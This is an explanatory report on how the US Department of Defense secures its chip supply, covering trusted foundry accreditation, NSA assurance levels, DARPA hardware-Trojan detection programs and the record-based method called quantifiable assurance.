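DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' Malta fab as a Category 1A supplier for its 12 nm process in the spring of 2023. DMEA's director said in Semiconductor Digest that this would give DoD the most advanced custom-chip node from any accredited supplier. TSMC and Samsung were already making 3 nm chips, so DoD's best trusted process was several generations behind the commercial market. GlobalFoundries had no plans for a finer process.

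DoD had also reached a $117 million agreement with GlobalFoundries in 2022 for chips made at Malta on an older 45 nm process. The company's *From Fab to the Field* lists both Malta and Burlington as accredited. Onsemi took over the East Fishkill fab.

In September 2023 DoD replaced the arrangement inherited from IBM. *GlobalFoundries Secures $3.1B DOD Microelectronics Supply Contract* (Edwards, 2023) reports that the new contract is worth up to $3.13 billion and covers work in Vermont and New York. DMEA describes it as a fixed-price contract under which the agency places orders as needs arise over ten years.

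The contract's $3.13 billion is a ceiling. The first order was for $17.3 million, about half of one percent of that, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award*. If the government kept spending $65 million a year, as it did on all trusted services in 2015, it would use about a fifth of the ceiling in ten years. DoD is still a minor customer at the Malta plant, which other buyers pay for and where GlobalFoundries has invested more than $15 billion, nearly five times the ceiling.

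### Rapid Assured Access

The 2023 contract left DoD dependent on GlobalFoundries for its most advanced trusted chips. In 2026 DMEA began looking for more foundries through the Rapid Assured Access program. Jamison (2026) reported in *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* that DMEA published the solicitation in late June, with offers due on July 27. TAPO would sign a contract with each of several foundries and could add more later. The foundries must have fabs in the continental United States that are already qualified for production. The contracts would share a $500 million ceiling.

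The main benefit is speed. TAPO would negotiate terms and prices with each foundry once, and weapons programs and defense contractors would then order under those terms. A small program that wants a few wafers would not have to negotiate on its own with a company that has little reason to deal with it. Foundries would also offer multi-project wafer runs, in which several customers share one set of masks and divide the cost.

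An earlier notice to industry, *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* (2026), shows how much the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) had changed its approach. The agency accredits trusted suppliers, but it was preparing to help programs buy from foundries without accreditation. It asked whether companies could offer an accredited trusted flow for work up to the Secret level, but stated that this was "not required". One of its example processes was 7 nm, which no accredited fab offers. DMEA also asked whether foundries could give 12 months' notice before ending production of a technology, half of what the first IBM contract had provided. These were market survey questions, not final terms.

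As far as public reports show, DMEA had not awarded any of these contracts by September 2026. Until it does, the program gives DoD no new access.

### The "zero trust" decision and section 224

While DMEA was working to keep GlobalFoundries, another part of DoD had concluded that the department could not get advanced chips through accreditation. In May 2020 DoD's director of research and engineering for modernization announced at an industry event that the trusted foundry model had failed. He said DoD would take a "zero trust" approach to buying chips, which meant assuming that nothing it buys is safe and validating everything before use.

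The director's office gave its reasons to the DoD Office of Inspector General, which published them in its *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). The first was that a state-of-the-art fab could not both meet the accreditation rules and survive commercially. Such a fab needs specialists so rare that it must recruit them worldwide, and commercial pressure was leaving the accredited fabs with increasingly obsolete technology. The second was that designers could now leave much of a chip's function to be programmed after manufacture. A foundry could then make the chip without receiving the most sensitive information, so there was less reason to require cleared staff.

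The second argument had already affected export rules. American arms regulations restrict sending the designs of custom military chips abroad or showing them to foreign nationals. In August 2019 the State Department clarified that these restrictions do not cover a chip as long as none of its defense-specific programmable elements have been programmed. DoD tried this policy on the chip for military GPS receivers.

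Malta's accreditation in 2023 is some evidence against the first argument. The plant is a large commercial fab with about 2,500 employees, and it qualified for DMEA's highest category while keeping its other customers. But it had already stopped pursuing new nodes, so its accreditation did not change what the Inspector General's staff wrote in 2022, that no state-of-the-art fab was accredited.

DoD also could not do everything the zero-trust slogan implied. In 2015 Hamilton had told Congress that the department used hundreds of thousands of microelectronic parts and "can't really test our way out of this problem". DoD planned to concentrate on custom chips and to rely heavily on data from design and production, using the method it called quantifiable assurance.

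In section 224 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law on December 20, 2019, Congress required DoD to set security standards for its chip supply by January 1, 2021. Chips and related services that DoD bought from January 1, 2023, would have to meet those standards. The section covers off-the-shelf parts as well as custom chips, so it reaches the great majority of DoD's chips, which the accreditation rule leaves out.

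DoD missed the first deadline. Officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that work had not begun in earnest until July 2020, and they also blamed the pandemic and the departure of key staff. The law gave them just over a year to consult several federal departments, chip suppliers, allied countries' suppliers, major industries and insurers. That was probably too little, but they let half that time pass before starting. A second draft of the standards for custom chips went out in July 2021. DoD expected to finish incorporating comments by the end of that year and then send a third draft to other agencies and industry. It planned separate standards for off-the-shelf parts, which the Inspector General did not examine.

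### The Inspector General's evaluation

From October 2020 to October 2021, the Inspector General's staff studied whether DoD was ready to move from accreditation to the new method. They reported on May 2, 2022, that DoD had plans, money and designated laboratories but lacked the standards and instructions it needed. They did not judge which method worked better.

Money was not the main obstacle. For fiscal 2022, the administration requested $243.2 million for secure design and developing quantifiable assurance, nearly four times the government's annual spending on trusted services in 2015.

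Laboratory capacity was a more serious problem. Under DoD's plan, JFAC would check every program's analysis of the risks to its custom chips. But JFAC's laboratories answer to their own commands, and its 2015 founding documents did not give DoD's head of microelectronics the power to decide whose request came first. Reviewers from DoD and industry also doubted that JFAC could handle the volume. DoD responded by allowing a military service to choose another assessor, which eases the bottleneck but could also let the service pick a more lenient one.

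DoD had intended NSA and the Navy's Crane laboratory to lead the work together, with Crane running the trials and NSA analyzing the threats. In April 2021 the head of NSA's cybersecurity directorate declined, because the agency could not expand its capacity in the time available. That August NSA sent a cost estimate for a supporting role, covering hardware analysis and assurance guidance.

The refusal left a gap at the start of the method, because a program cannot weigh countermeasures without knowing which attacks to expect. The Inspector General recommended that DoD find the resources for NSA's part or give the job to another organization. NSA soon returned to the work and now publishes DoD's guidance on chip assurance, including the 2026 catalog of threats.

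### Accreditation remained the rule

DoD's replies to the evaluation were much more cautious than the 2020 announcement. In February 2022 the office that had declared the trusted foundry model a failure accepted both of the Inspector General's recommendations. It added that quantifiable assurance was "not intended to replace" accreditation. Programs would get credit for using accredited suppliers but would still have to address threats that accreditation did not cover.

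According to the Inspector General's summary, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering went further in April. He wrote that DoD could not plan a transition to the new method until someone had proved that it gave the required protection, and that DoD still had to work out how the method would affect the cost, schedule and performance of existing programs. He also complained that the evaluation had mischaracterized the effectiveness of trusted foundries.

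The Inspector General replied that the evaluation had not discussed their effectiveness, and quoted documents that the same organization had supplied at the outset. One contained a promise to "replace outdated security protocols" based on Trusted Foundry, and another described trusted certification as "being phased out". The deputy provided no documents to show otherwise.

His position was sensible as engineering, because giving up a working safeguard for an untested one would be reckless. But it fits poorly with the public statement of 2020 and with section 224, which set a date for standards whether or not the method was ready. DoD appears to have announced the end of the old model before it had evidence for the new one, and then retreated.

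DoD never dropped its accreditation requirement for custom chips. Accreditation was still mandatory for applicable systems when the Inspector General reported in 2022, and DoD kept the requirement when it reissued Instruction 5200.44 in 2024. A change in the chain of command may have helped the program survive. In January 2021, eight months after the "failed" speech, DMEA moved from the research and engineering office to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, so the program's strongest critics no longer ran it. The 2025 instruction kept accredited suppliers as the first choice, but a defense program that needs chips made at a node finer than 12 nm has to use one of the instruction's other routes.

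## How a program decides how much assurance a chip needs

Gathering evidence about a chip takes time and money, so a program that cannot rely on accreditation alone must first decide how much evidence it needs. NSA and JFAC published a procedure for this in July 2022. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines hardware assurance as "an evidence-supported level of confidence" that a chip has no hidden features or unintended behavior resulting from an adversary or a known vulnerability. The procedure covers ASICs, FPGAs and other chips whose function is custom or configurable.

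A program first gives its whole system one of three Levels of Assurance, from LoA1 to LoA3. It then grades each component and looks up the attacks it must counter at that grade. The levels deal mainly with integrity, so a chip could meet LoA3 even if its only supplier were about to close.

### Grading the system

The system's grade depends on the harm to the nation if the system fails or an adversary subverts it.

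| Level | If the system fails | If an adversary subverts it |
|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | The government loses a meaningful capability, but DoD's essential operations continue | Harm to US personnel, property or interests |
| LoA2 | The consequences are grave and essential operations may suffer, but backups can take over and the failure does not spread across many systems | Serious harm |
| LoA3 | The consequences are extremely grave, essential operations stop, and the failure may spread across many systems or threaten the government's existence | Exceptionally grave harm |

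The wording resembles the government's definitions of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information, which also rank harm as ordinary, serious or exceptionally grave. A ship's radar would probably be LoA1 if other ships' radars could immediately take over its job. A nuclear attack warning system would probably be LoA3. The guidance does not apply to a system that does not meet the LoA1 criteria, though NSA suggests that the system's program consider the LoA1 protections anyway.

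The criteria can give conflicting answers. Suppose many weapons depend on one military timing service, and its failure would disable them without threatening the country's survival. The service does not qualify for LoA2, because an LoA2 failure must not spread across many systems. But NSA's shorter version of the rule places dramatic failures that pose no existential threat in LoA2. A cautious program would choose LoA3.

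The final decision on the system's grade belongs to the Milestone Decision Authority, the official who approves a program's move from one phase of development to the next.

### Grading the components

At first, every critical component gets the same grade as the system. The program can then lower some of the grades after a criticality analysis, which it needs anyway under Instruction 5200.44. The analysis rates each component by what its failure would do to the system's mission. The program combines that rating with the system's grade, using NSA's table:

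| System's level | Negligible effect | Partial or acceptable loss | Significant or unacceptable loss | Total mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | No level | No level | LoA1 | LoA1 |
| LoA2 | LoA1 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA2 |
| LoA3 | LoA1 | LoA2 | LoA3 | LoA3 |

The two right-hand columns are identical, so a program can gain by arguing that the loss from a component's failure is acceptable, but not by arguing that the failure would only cripple the mission instead of ending it.

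NSA illustrates the procedure with an airplane. The decision authority and the program grade the whole aircraft LoA3, and the program first gives all the aircraft's critical components the same grade. After the criticality analysis, the ground speed sensor drops to LoA1 (a negligible effect in the table) and the flight controls to LoA2 (a partial or acceptable loss), while the encrypted communications stay at LoA3 (at least a significant loss).

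One reader described the example in a comment on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022) and was a bit surprised by the component grades. The grade for the flight controls is odd, since an aircraft that loses them may crash. It makes sense only if the aircraft has a backup that an attack on the main controls would not affect.

The system's grade strongly affects the level each part needs. If the decision authority had graded the same aircraft LoA2, the flight controls would need only LoA1 and the communications LoA2. If it had graded the aircraft LoA1, only the communications would have a level.

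### Connected components

A component that does little can still give an attacker a way to reach something important. NSA gives the example of a power distribution chip that may be simple and handle nothing sensitive, but would let an adversary who controlled it shut down everything it supplies. NSA therefore limits how far a program can lower a component's assurance level. A networked component's level may not be lower than that of any component with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection.

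A trusted relationship exists when one device supplies input to another that has the authority to act on it. Devices on the same data bus or network also pose a risk to each other, even if they are not supposed to communicate.

This rule could raise two of the grades in the aircraft example. If the flight controls act on readings from the ground speed sensor, the sensor needs at least LoA2. If the flight controls also share an unfiltered bus with the encrypted communications, they need LoA3, and so does the sensor. The three components can keep their grades of LoA1, LoA2 and LoA3 only if the designers have separated them or put filters between them.

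Every component on a single unfiltered network takes the grade of the most critical one. A program can pay for that much assurance everywhere or redesign the system to isolate its critical parts. Isolation also adds cost, because a filter chip connected directly to an LoA3 component would presumably need LoA3 itself.

### Which attacks count at each level

The component's grade determines which attacks the program must counter. NSA and JFAC sort attacks by their cost and usefulness to the adversary. Cost covers the access, the technology, and the investment of money, labor and time that an attack requires. Usefulness covers the value of the effect and its "targetability", which is how well the attacker can control where and when the effect occurs.

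| Criterion | LoA1 | Added at LoA2 | Added at LoA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy point | One difficult point, or several easy ones | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Public tools, or simple advances on them | Not publicly available, but practical to build with little risk of failure | Feasible, though perhaps nobody has built it |
| Investment | Up to about six person-years of expert work | Up to 50 work-years across many fields | A national program |
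| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Plants a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | The attacker controls the target and timing | Affects only some systems, and the attacker cannot choose which | Blind: hard to aim, time or predict |

An attack counts at LoA1 only if it fits all five LoA1 criteria. If it exceeds any of them, programs address it at a higher level. The levels are cumulative, so an LoA2 component also needs protection against LoA1 attacks.

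Adversaries are most likely to try attacks that are cheap and effective, so every graded system needs protection from those. The most critical systems must also guard against the least useful attacks. These are unlikely, and the expense of countering them is justified only when losing the system would be catastrophic.

Two attacks on the radar chip show how the sorting works. In the first, a design engineer without a clearance adds a circuit that blanks the display when it receives a certain signal. This is an LoA1 attack because it needs one person, ordinary design software and probably less than six person-years of work, and the attacker can trigger it at will.

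In the second, someone at a foreign-owned foundry adjusts the process so that transistors wear out early. This attack may be just as easy, since NSA counts a foreign-owned company in the supply chain as an easy point of access and factory equipment in normal use as public technology. But the attacker can't choose when the chips fail, so the attack counts only at LoA3, and an LoA2 missile program would not have to counter it. That is reasonable if the damage is small and random, but less so if the same chip is in every missile in the stockpile. NSA does count a distinctive change in operating conditions as a trigger, so if the chips wore out only in conditions found only in combat, the attack could count at a lower level.

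### How far a clearance counts

The access criterion also bears on the Air Force panel's complaint that accreditation relies on trusting people. At LoA1, NSA treats any single uncleared American as an easy point of access, along with any internet-connected network, whatever its other security measures. It treats a cleared American as a difficult point of access, so a program need not assume at LoA1 that one has turned hostile. At LoA2, the program must assume this and consider attacks that require access through one cleared person, one computer network physically cut off from others, or shipping arrangements approved for Secret or Top Secret material. At LoA3, it must also consider several people, with or without clearances, working together at different stages.

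A trusted supplier's cleared workforce therefore protects well against many LoA1 attacks but only partly against attacks above that level. NSA concedes that the government has no specific way to assess whether a person is likely to take part in sabotage, and it accepts redundancy as an equally valid safeguard. By this standard, an uncleared engineer whose work a second person independently checks may be as safe as a cleared engineer working alone.

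### Where the grading depends on judgment

Much of the procedure, which NSA calls "consistent and measurable", depends on structured judgments. Two officials could disagree about whether the loss of a radar would be "grave", or whether a degraded flight-control system would be "acceptable". The only numbers in the threat criteria, six years and 50 years of labor, are estimates of what an attacker would need, and NSA does not explain how it chose them. NSA also does not define a filtered connection, although a filter can lower a component's required grade by one or two levels.

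The people who choose a chip's level of assurance may have a reason to choose a low one, because higher levels can require more work and the decision authority also has to keep the program moving. NSA expects programs to reach LoA1 with purely commercial technology, as long as they use chips currently in production. LoA2 and LoA3 may require government-owned circuit designs, extra steps in the design process, screening by specialist laboratories, or an evaluation by JFAC. JFAC can advise on a component's level before the preliminary design review and on countermeasures before the critical design review, when the design is nearly final. NSA says every program should have JFAC review its risk analysis by the critical design review, but a program that waits until then to involve JFAC may find it expensive to change the design.

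At LoA3, the program usually needs its own threat analysis. A JFAC laboratory can help the program rule out attacks that are blind, of little value and extremely expensive. The program cannot rule out a blind attack that is cheap.

The threats can also change after the program has set its grades. NSA counts published academic research as public technology, so a technique that only a government laboratory could use when the program began might become an LoA1 attack once researchers publish it. A program whose weapon will serve for 30 years would need to repeat this part of the analysis periodically.

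### The FPGA guides

Once a program has its grades, it uses a guide for its type of chip and level. Each guide lists countermeasures that JFAC has already evaluated, and the program adds the ones it selects to its program protection plan. The guides are meant to avoid a custom study of every system, which could overload JFAC's laboratories.

NSA published guides for FPGAs at all three levels by June 2023 and has since updated the first. They cover up to ten threats. Some concern the blank chip, such as malicious counterfeits and known flaws in a product family. Others arise from a contractor's work, such as designing the configuration, licensing third-party IP, and loading keys during assembly. An adversary could also swap the configuration file on a chip already in a weapon, or compromise the complete single-board computer that contains the chip.

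The differences between the guides reflect the cost and usefulness criteria. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), the current FPGA guide for LoA1, requires a program to consider that an adversary might substitute a doctored copy of the design software. The program does not have to counter an adversary who alters a whole family of FPGAs while the manufacturer is designing it, although JFAC asks even LoA1 programs to report which FPGAs they use so that JFAC can work on that threat. Altering a whole family presumably takes more effort, and it would affect every customer for the chip instead of one chosen weapon.

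The LoA2 guide, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), does include that threat, and it adds the possibility that an adversary corrupts the design software while the vendor is developing it. The LoA3 guide, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), covers ten threats, like the LoA2 guide. LoA3 therefore seems to differ from LoA2 in how capable an attacker the program must plan for.

NSA also published a separate process for reviewing third-party IP at each assurance level, so the same licensed circuit can require closer inspection in one chip than in another.

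### The 2026 guides for custom chips

Guidance for custom chips (ASICs) came later. On August 25, 2026, more than four years after defining the levels, NSA released a catalog of threats to ASICs and a guide to countering them at LoA1. According to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the catalog groups threats into 18 categories by their common characteristics and countermeasures. Both documents cover deliberate attacks, so accidental design errors are left to ordinary engineering.

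The categories include design requirements, IT systems, design software and third-party IP. Rambus gives a longer list of 17 points where the LoA1 guide considers a compromise possible, which probably overlaps heavily with the 18 categories:

| Part of the process | Points of possible compromise |
|---|---|
| Requirements and working environment | Design requirements, IT systems, design software, the scripts that run it |
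| The design | Third-party IP, hardware description code, netlists, the foundry's process data, physical layout, tapeout |
| Manufacture | Wafer production, testing, personalization, dicing, packaging |
| After manufacture | Delivery, user documentation |

Tapeout is the release of the finished layout for manufacturing. Personalization gives individual chips their own data, such as keys or serial numbers. User documentation is a less obvious target, but a false instruction in a manual could lead an honest engineer to leave a test port open in a finished weapon.

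The LoA1 guide keeps the existing rule that a program must use accredited suppliers unless it requests a waiver. The program should also add checks wherever any part of the chip's development or manufacture happens outside accredited suppliers, or wherever it decides that accredited work needs more validation. Almost every modern ASIC probably meets the first condition, because DMEA has no accreditation category for makers of design software and most designs include third-party IP.

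The added checks begin with a plan for how the program will assure the chip and what it will require in its contracts. The program protects the computers engineers use for design work and limits each person's access by role. It also controls the design repository, plans verification and testing, and sets conditions that each design file must meet before the team accepts it. For the radar chip, these controls might prevent a layout engineer from editing the original requirements, or stop the team from accepting a netlist that has changed since its last verification.

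PQShield, which licenses cryptographic circuits, reports in *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* that the catalog treats third-party IP as untrusted until someone has independently verified it. For LoA1, the article describes source-code audits, controls on test equipment, and checks of the layout after tapeout. The layout checks are partly meant to ensure that nobody has removed protections against side-channel attacks, in which an adversary recovers a secret key by measuring something like the chip's power use.

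PQShield says the guide "mandates" such checks. That is probably too strong, because IC News, citing NSA, describes a choice of countermeasures that users can tailor to their needs. The guide is based on public examples and the knowledge of JFAC's experts in chip design, manufacturing and supply chains. That is a sensible basis for advice, but it does not show how often the recommended checks would catch a real attack.

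### What the custom-chip guide leaves out

The guide is mainly for packages that contain a single die. Its main scope excludes multi-chip modules, which combine several dies, and 3D packaging, which stacks them, although some of the advice may still apply. This is a serious limit for leading-edge products, many of which, including AI accelerators, combine several dies in one package. Rambus points out that assuring each die does not show that the assembled product is secure, because the dies have to identify each other, exchange data and control access to shared resources. Rambus sells chip security technology and so has an interest in the problem, but its point follows from NSA's own rule about connected components.

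The guide also excludes firmware and software that run on the chip, so the program could follow all of its advice for the radar chip and still receive a chip that runs malicious firmware. The FPGA guides go further and cover the configuration file that a contractor loads after manufacture. The ASIC guide also treats confidentiality as a separate security matter, except where it overlaps with assurance. Tampering that removes a side-channel protection would fall under both, because the altered chip then leaks its keys.

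### The guides that have not appeared

In 2022, NSA listed nine guides as available or anticipated, three each for FPGAs, custom chips and off-the-shelf parts, with one per level. Of these, only the three FPGA guides and the LoA1 guide for custom chips appear on NSA's list of published guidance, whose newest entries are the two ASIC documents of August 2026.

Two of the missing guides are for custom chips at LoA2 and LoA3, where a failure would do the most damage. Both are planned. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the LoA1 guide was the first of three planned publications. The absence of the LoA2 guide may matter more for now, because NSA already expects LoA3 programs to work directly with JFAC or other experts. LoA2 programs were supposed to be able to choose from a list of approved countermeasures, but those using custom chips have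 no such list.

The other three missing guides are for off-the-shelf parts, which make up the great majority of DoD's chips. These guides would be harder to write because most of the advice for custom chips assumes that the program can control who works on the design or inspect the files, and the buyer of an ordinary commercial processor can usually do neither. The FPGA guides are the nearest substitute, since an FPGA is also a commercial product when it leaves the factory. Their advice on counterfeits might carry over, but their advice on protecting the configuration would not help with chips that have no configuration to protect.

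The connected-component rule makes this gap more serious. Suppose a commercial processor shares an unfiltered bus with an LoA3 encryption chip. If the rule applies to every component on the network, as its wording suggests, the processor needs LoA3 too, but NSA has published no guide to reaching that level for an off-the-shelf part. The program would have to isolate the processor, replace it, or ask a JFAC laboratory to help determine what evidence would be enough.

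## How to check a chip from a fab that is not accredited

A program that uses an unaccredited fab can gather technical evidence about its chip by inspecting finished chips and comparing them with the design, or by examining the records that designers and factories keep while making it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent about a decade developing ways to inspect chips. The method based on records is called quantifiable assurance, and it is the approach behind DoD's 2020 "zero trust" announcement.

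### Looking for a hidden circuit

Engineers call a hidden malicious circuit a hardware Trojan. *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a white paper from the electronics division of the National Defense Industrial Association, describes three ways to look for one.

Logic testing feeds inputs to the chip and checks the outputs. It fails if the Trojan activates only on a rare input. Suppose the radar chip's hidden circuit responds only to one particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it.

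Side-channel analysis measures physical effects such as power use, heat and signal delay. Extra circuitry changes these slightly even while it is dormant, so the tester doesn't need to find the trigger. But normal manufacturing variation between chips can hide a small Trojan. The tester also needs a chip known to be clean for comparison, which is hard to get if the suspect foundry made all of them.

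In reverse engineering, a laboratory images the chip's layers, usually removing them one at a time, then reconstructs the circuit and compares it with the design. This is the most direct of the three methods, but it is slow and expensive and usually destroys the chip.

### DARPA's TRUST program

DARPA set up the TRUST in Integrated Circuits program to measure how well such methods could work. In *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), Collins, who was deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the program, described its three tasks as finding changes made while engineers design a custom chip, changes made at the foundry, and changes to FPGAs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a red team that played the adversary, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute made test chips, and contractors including Raytheon and BAE Systems developed the detection methods. DARPA began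 the qualifying rounds in January 2008 by sending three contractors four identical versions of a chip, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *DARPA Sponsors a Hunt For Malware In Microchips*.

DARPA's *TRUST*, the agency's summary of the program, states that the contractors had to find any change to a chip, whether or not it was malicious. Searching for any change means not having to guess what a Trojan looks like. But the comparison method has to recognize and ignore the harmless changes that foundries routinely make to the metal wiring so that they can polish each layer flat.

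*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the targets for the first of the program's three one-year phases. A contractor had 480 hours of human and machine time to check a chip with 100,000 transistors. The contractor had to detect 90 percent of the altered transistors, or 80 percent if the change came during the design of a custom chip, and could wrongly flag no more than one unaltered transistor in 1,000.

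These rates apply to individual transistors, not to whole chips. A contractor that only just met the false-alarm target would flag about 100 transistors on a clean chip, and someone would have to work out whether any of them mattered. But the searcher needs to find only part of a Trojan. If a Trojan had 10 transistors and the searcher had an independent 90 percent chance of spotting each one, the searcher would miss the whole circuit once in 10 billion attempts. The chances are not independent, though, because a method that misses one transistor in a well-hidden circuit will probably miss its neighbors too.

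Wilt and colleagues also calculated how much testing it would take to show that a contractor had met the targets. To establish 90 percent detection with 90 percent confidence, the red team would have to alter at least 21 transistors. If it altered only 21, the contractor would have to find them all, and if it altered 1,000, the contractor would have to find 913. A method that gives only one result per chip, for the chip as a whole, would need many test chips to establish its false-alarm rate.

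The first-phase targets were far below what checking a modern chip requires. Large processors now have tens of billions of transistors. At 100,000 transistors every 480 hours, checking 10 billion would take about 5,500 years of combined human and machine time. DARPA required contractors to check more transistors in less time in each later phase, but did not report in its summary whether they met any of the targets. DoD viewed physical analysis more favorably by 2014, which is some indirect evidence of progress.

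Collins thought the design task was perhaps the hardest. Ordinary design tools check that a chip does everything in its specification, but they generally do not check that it does nothing else. The radar chip could pass every test in its requirements and still contain the circuit that blanks the display. Engineers can run the design through tools from different vendors and compare the results. Third-party IP makes tampering harder to identify because licensed blocks often contain unused functions, so an extra function is not necessarily malicious.

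FPGAs had a different problem because the buyer's configuration passes through the manufacturer's secret software, and in 2008 nobody could verify the resulting file without relying on the manufacturer. DARPA wanted independent ways to check that the file did only what the specification required, that it had loaded correctly, and that nobody had changed it later. It also wanted a way to identify each FPGA, so that a user could tell if someone had swapped it.

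Wilt and colleagues argue that a supplier's good record cannot establish that its next chip is sound. An adversary inside a foundry might leave a hundred designs alone and alter only the one worth the risk of getting caught. The buyer therefore has to check every design separately, using measurements that the adversary could not have made or influenced. Quantifiable assurance has trouble meeting this standard.

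### IRIS, SHIELD and secure design

DARPA followed TRUST with Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), issuing a solicitation in September 2010. TRUST had looked for changes to a design. According to DARPA's *IRIS*, the new program addressed the worry that parts from offshore foundries might not meet their stated specifications for performance and reliability. This problem is closer to that of someone who buys an ordinary commercial chip and can compare it only with its data sheet.

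Defense Industry Daily reported that the Information Sciences Institute received a $6.6 million contract in February 2011 to supply benchmark test chips. The institute planned about ten designs over three years, building on the results of TRUST, according to USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011). The clearest public result is an advanced scanning optical microscope that SRI International, one of the contractors, provided to the Navy's Crane laboratory for detecting counterfeits, according to DARPA (2014). Research on a third phase continued until May 2018, according to a grant record, the Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III*. IRIS thus gave a DoD laboratory a useful tool for examining real parts, but that is much less than a routine test for Trojans.

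DARPA announced SHIELD in 2014 to detect counterfeit and swapped parts. The goal was a tag, a chip about 0.1 mm on a side and costing less than a cent, that a manufacturer could put inside another chip's package. The tag would carry an encrypted identity and sensors that recorded signs of tampering, and a buyer would read it with a probe. A depot could use it to reject a used or fake part, but a part would still pass as genuine if a designer had added a Trojan before the manufacturer sealed the package.

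In March 2019, DARPA announced Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), a program that shifted the effort from inspecting chips to designing them securely (DARPA, 2019). It aimed to develop software that would automatically build defenses into a chip, so that design teams would not each need their own security specialists. All About Circuits lists four kinds of attack that the program addressed: side-channel attacks, hardware Trojans, reverse engineering and supply-chain attacks. A designer could weigh security against economic goals for each chip. This approach might make a chip harder to attack, but the buyer would still need evidence that the foundry had made the design as submitted.

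### How many chips to inspect

The most thorough inspection destroys the chip, so a program has to judge the chips it uses from the ones it has taken apart. Suppose someone has altered a fraction *f* of a large batch, and inspection always finds the change. Each chip picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*, so a sample of *n* chips misses the tampering with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have at least a 95 percent chance of finding it, the program must inspect enough chips that (1 − *f*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

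| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Inspection works much better against attacks that affect every chip than against those that affect only a few. Someone at the foundry who alters the masks changes every chip made from them, so thoroughly inspecting one chip is enough. But if someone at the packaging house swaps a few dies, the program may have to destroy hundreds of chips to find one of the swapped dies.

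In the earlier radar example, the packager returned 1,700 finished chips. If 17 of them (1 percent) are substitutes, the program would have to destroy 274 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This is slightly fewer than the table shows because the batch is small. If the packager swapped only one chip, the program could destroy 299 and still have only an 18 percent chance of finding it before it went into a ship's radar.

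The table's figures also depend on perfect inspection. If inspectors recognize an altered chip only 90 percent of the time, the number of chips they must inspect rises from 299 to 332. Time is a bigger problem. At TRUST's first-phase limit of 480 hours a chip, inspecting 299 simple chips would take more than 16 years of combined human and machine time. A laboratory could split the work among many machines, but few weapons programs could afford that.

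### How quantifiable assurance works

Quantifiable assurance reduces dependence on inspection by collecting evidence throughout design and production. DoD told its Office of Inspector General that the method has three parts: an analysis of the risks to the chip, a plan for dealing with them, and an evaluation of both. Under the policy DoD was drafting in 2021, a program would do this for each custom chip and put the results in its program protection plan.

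The core of the risk analysis is attack-countermeasure analysis. The program starts with the chip's risk profile, the attacks it expects, how serious each would be, and the countermeasures available. It matches countermeasures to attacks and then estimates how much risk would remain. For the radar chip, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Attack | Countermeasure | Evidence | Remaining risk |
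|---|---|---|---|
| A layout engineer adds a circuit | A second engineer compares the layout with the approved netlist | Both files and the comparison log | Someone had already altered the netlist |
| Foundry staff make extra wafers | The program reconciles wafers started, shipped and scrapped | The foundry's production records | Someone falsified the records |
| A packager swaps dies | The program reads an ID on each die before and after packaging | The two lists of IDs | Someone copied the IDs |

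The risk plan sets out which countermeasures the program will use and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the netlist is a concern, the program might pay for another review of it. Using an accredited supplier also counts as a countermeasure. The program might accept the risk that someone copies a die's ID because it considers this too difficult to be likely, but it has to give its reasons.

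Someone outside the program then evaluates the analysis and the plan for "completeness and correctness". An evaluator might notice that the table above omits theft of the layout file, or that the second engineer reports to the first. DoD planned to give these evaluators, from JFAC or elsewhere, written instructions and to have assessments done both before and after the foundry makes the chip. The earlier assessment can save more money, because fixing a layout on a computer is much cheaper than replacing a set of masks.

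### What the records can reveal

A modern fab already records a great deal of data to find out why some chips fail. A congressional committee, quoted by Coleman, noted in 2022 that commercial chip companies use such data for quality control and to protect their designs. Quantifiable assurance uses the same data to check whether anyone has tampered with a chip.

One way to check a chip is to look for unexpected delays in its production, which might have given someone a chance to tamper with the wafers. Wafers move through a fab in batches called lots, and the factory's software logs when each lot enters and leaves each machine. If a radar chip's lot sat for three days between two steps that are normally four hours apart, the evaluator would ask why. The likely answer is a broken machine or an urgent order from a bigger customer, and the maintenance log could confirm a breakdown. Timing data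 doesn't help if an attacker altered the design before the lot started.

Production counts can reveal whether a foundry made extra wafers to copy a chip. Suppose the program ordered 10 wafers of the radar chip and the records show that the foundry started 12. The foundry should be able to account for the other two, perhaps as scrap. The machine that prints the pattern may also have logged how many wafers it exposed with the program's masks, which would give a second count to check against the first. Coleman cites overproduction as a case where manufacturing data protects a design's confidentiality, although the method is mainly for integrity. These counts would not reveal that an employee had copied the design file and sent it elsewhere.

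An evaluator can also compare how the fab treated the program's lot with how it treated other lots on the same process. Differences in temperature, gas flow or etching time could indicate an attack that makes transistors wear out early. Reverse engineering could easily miss this attack because every transistor and wire would be in the right place. The comparison works only if the attacker targeted one customer. Changing the process for every lot would leave no difference to find, but it would also damage every other customer's chips and probably attract attention.

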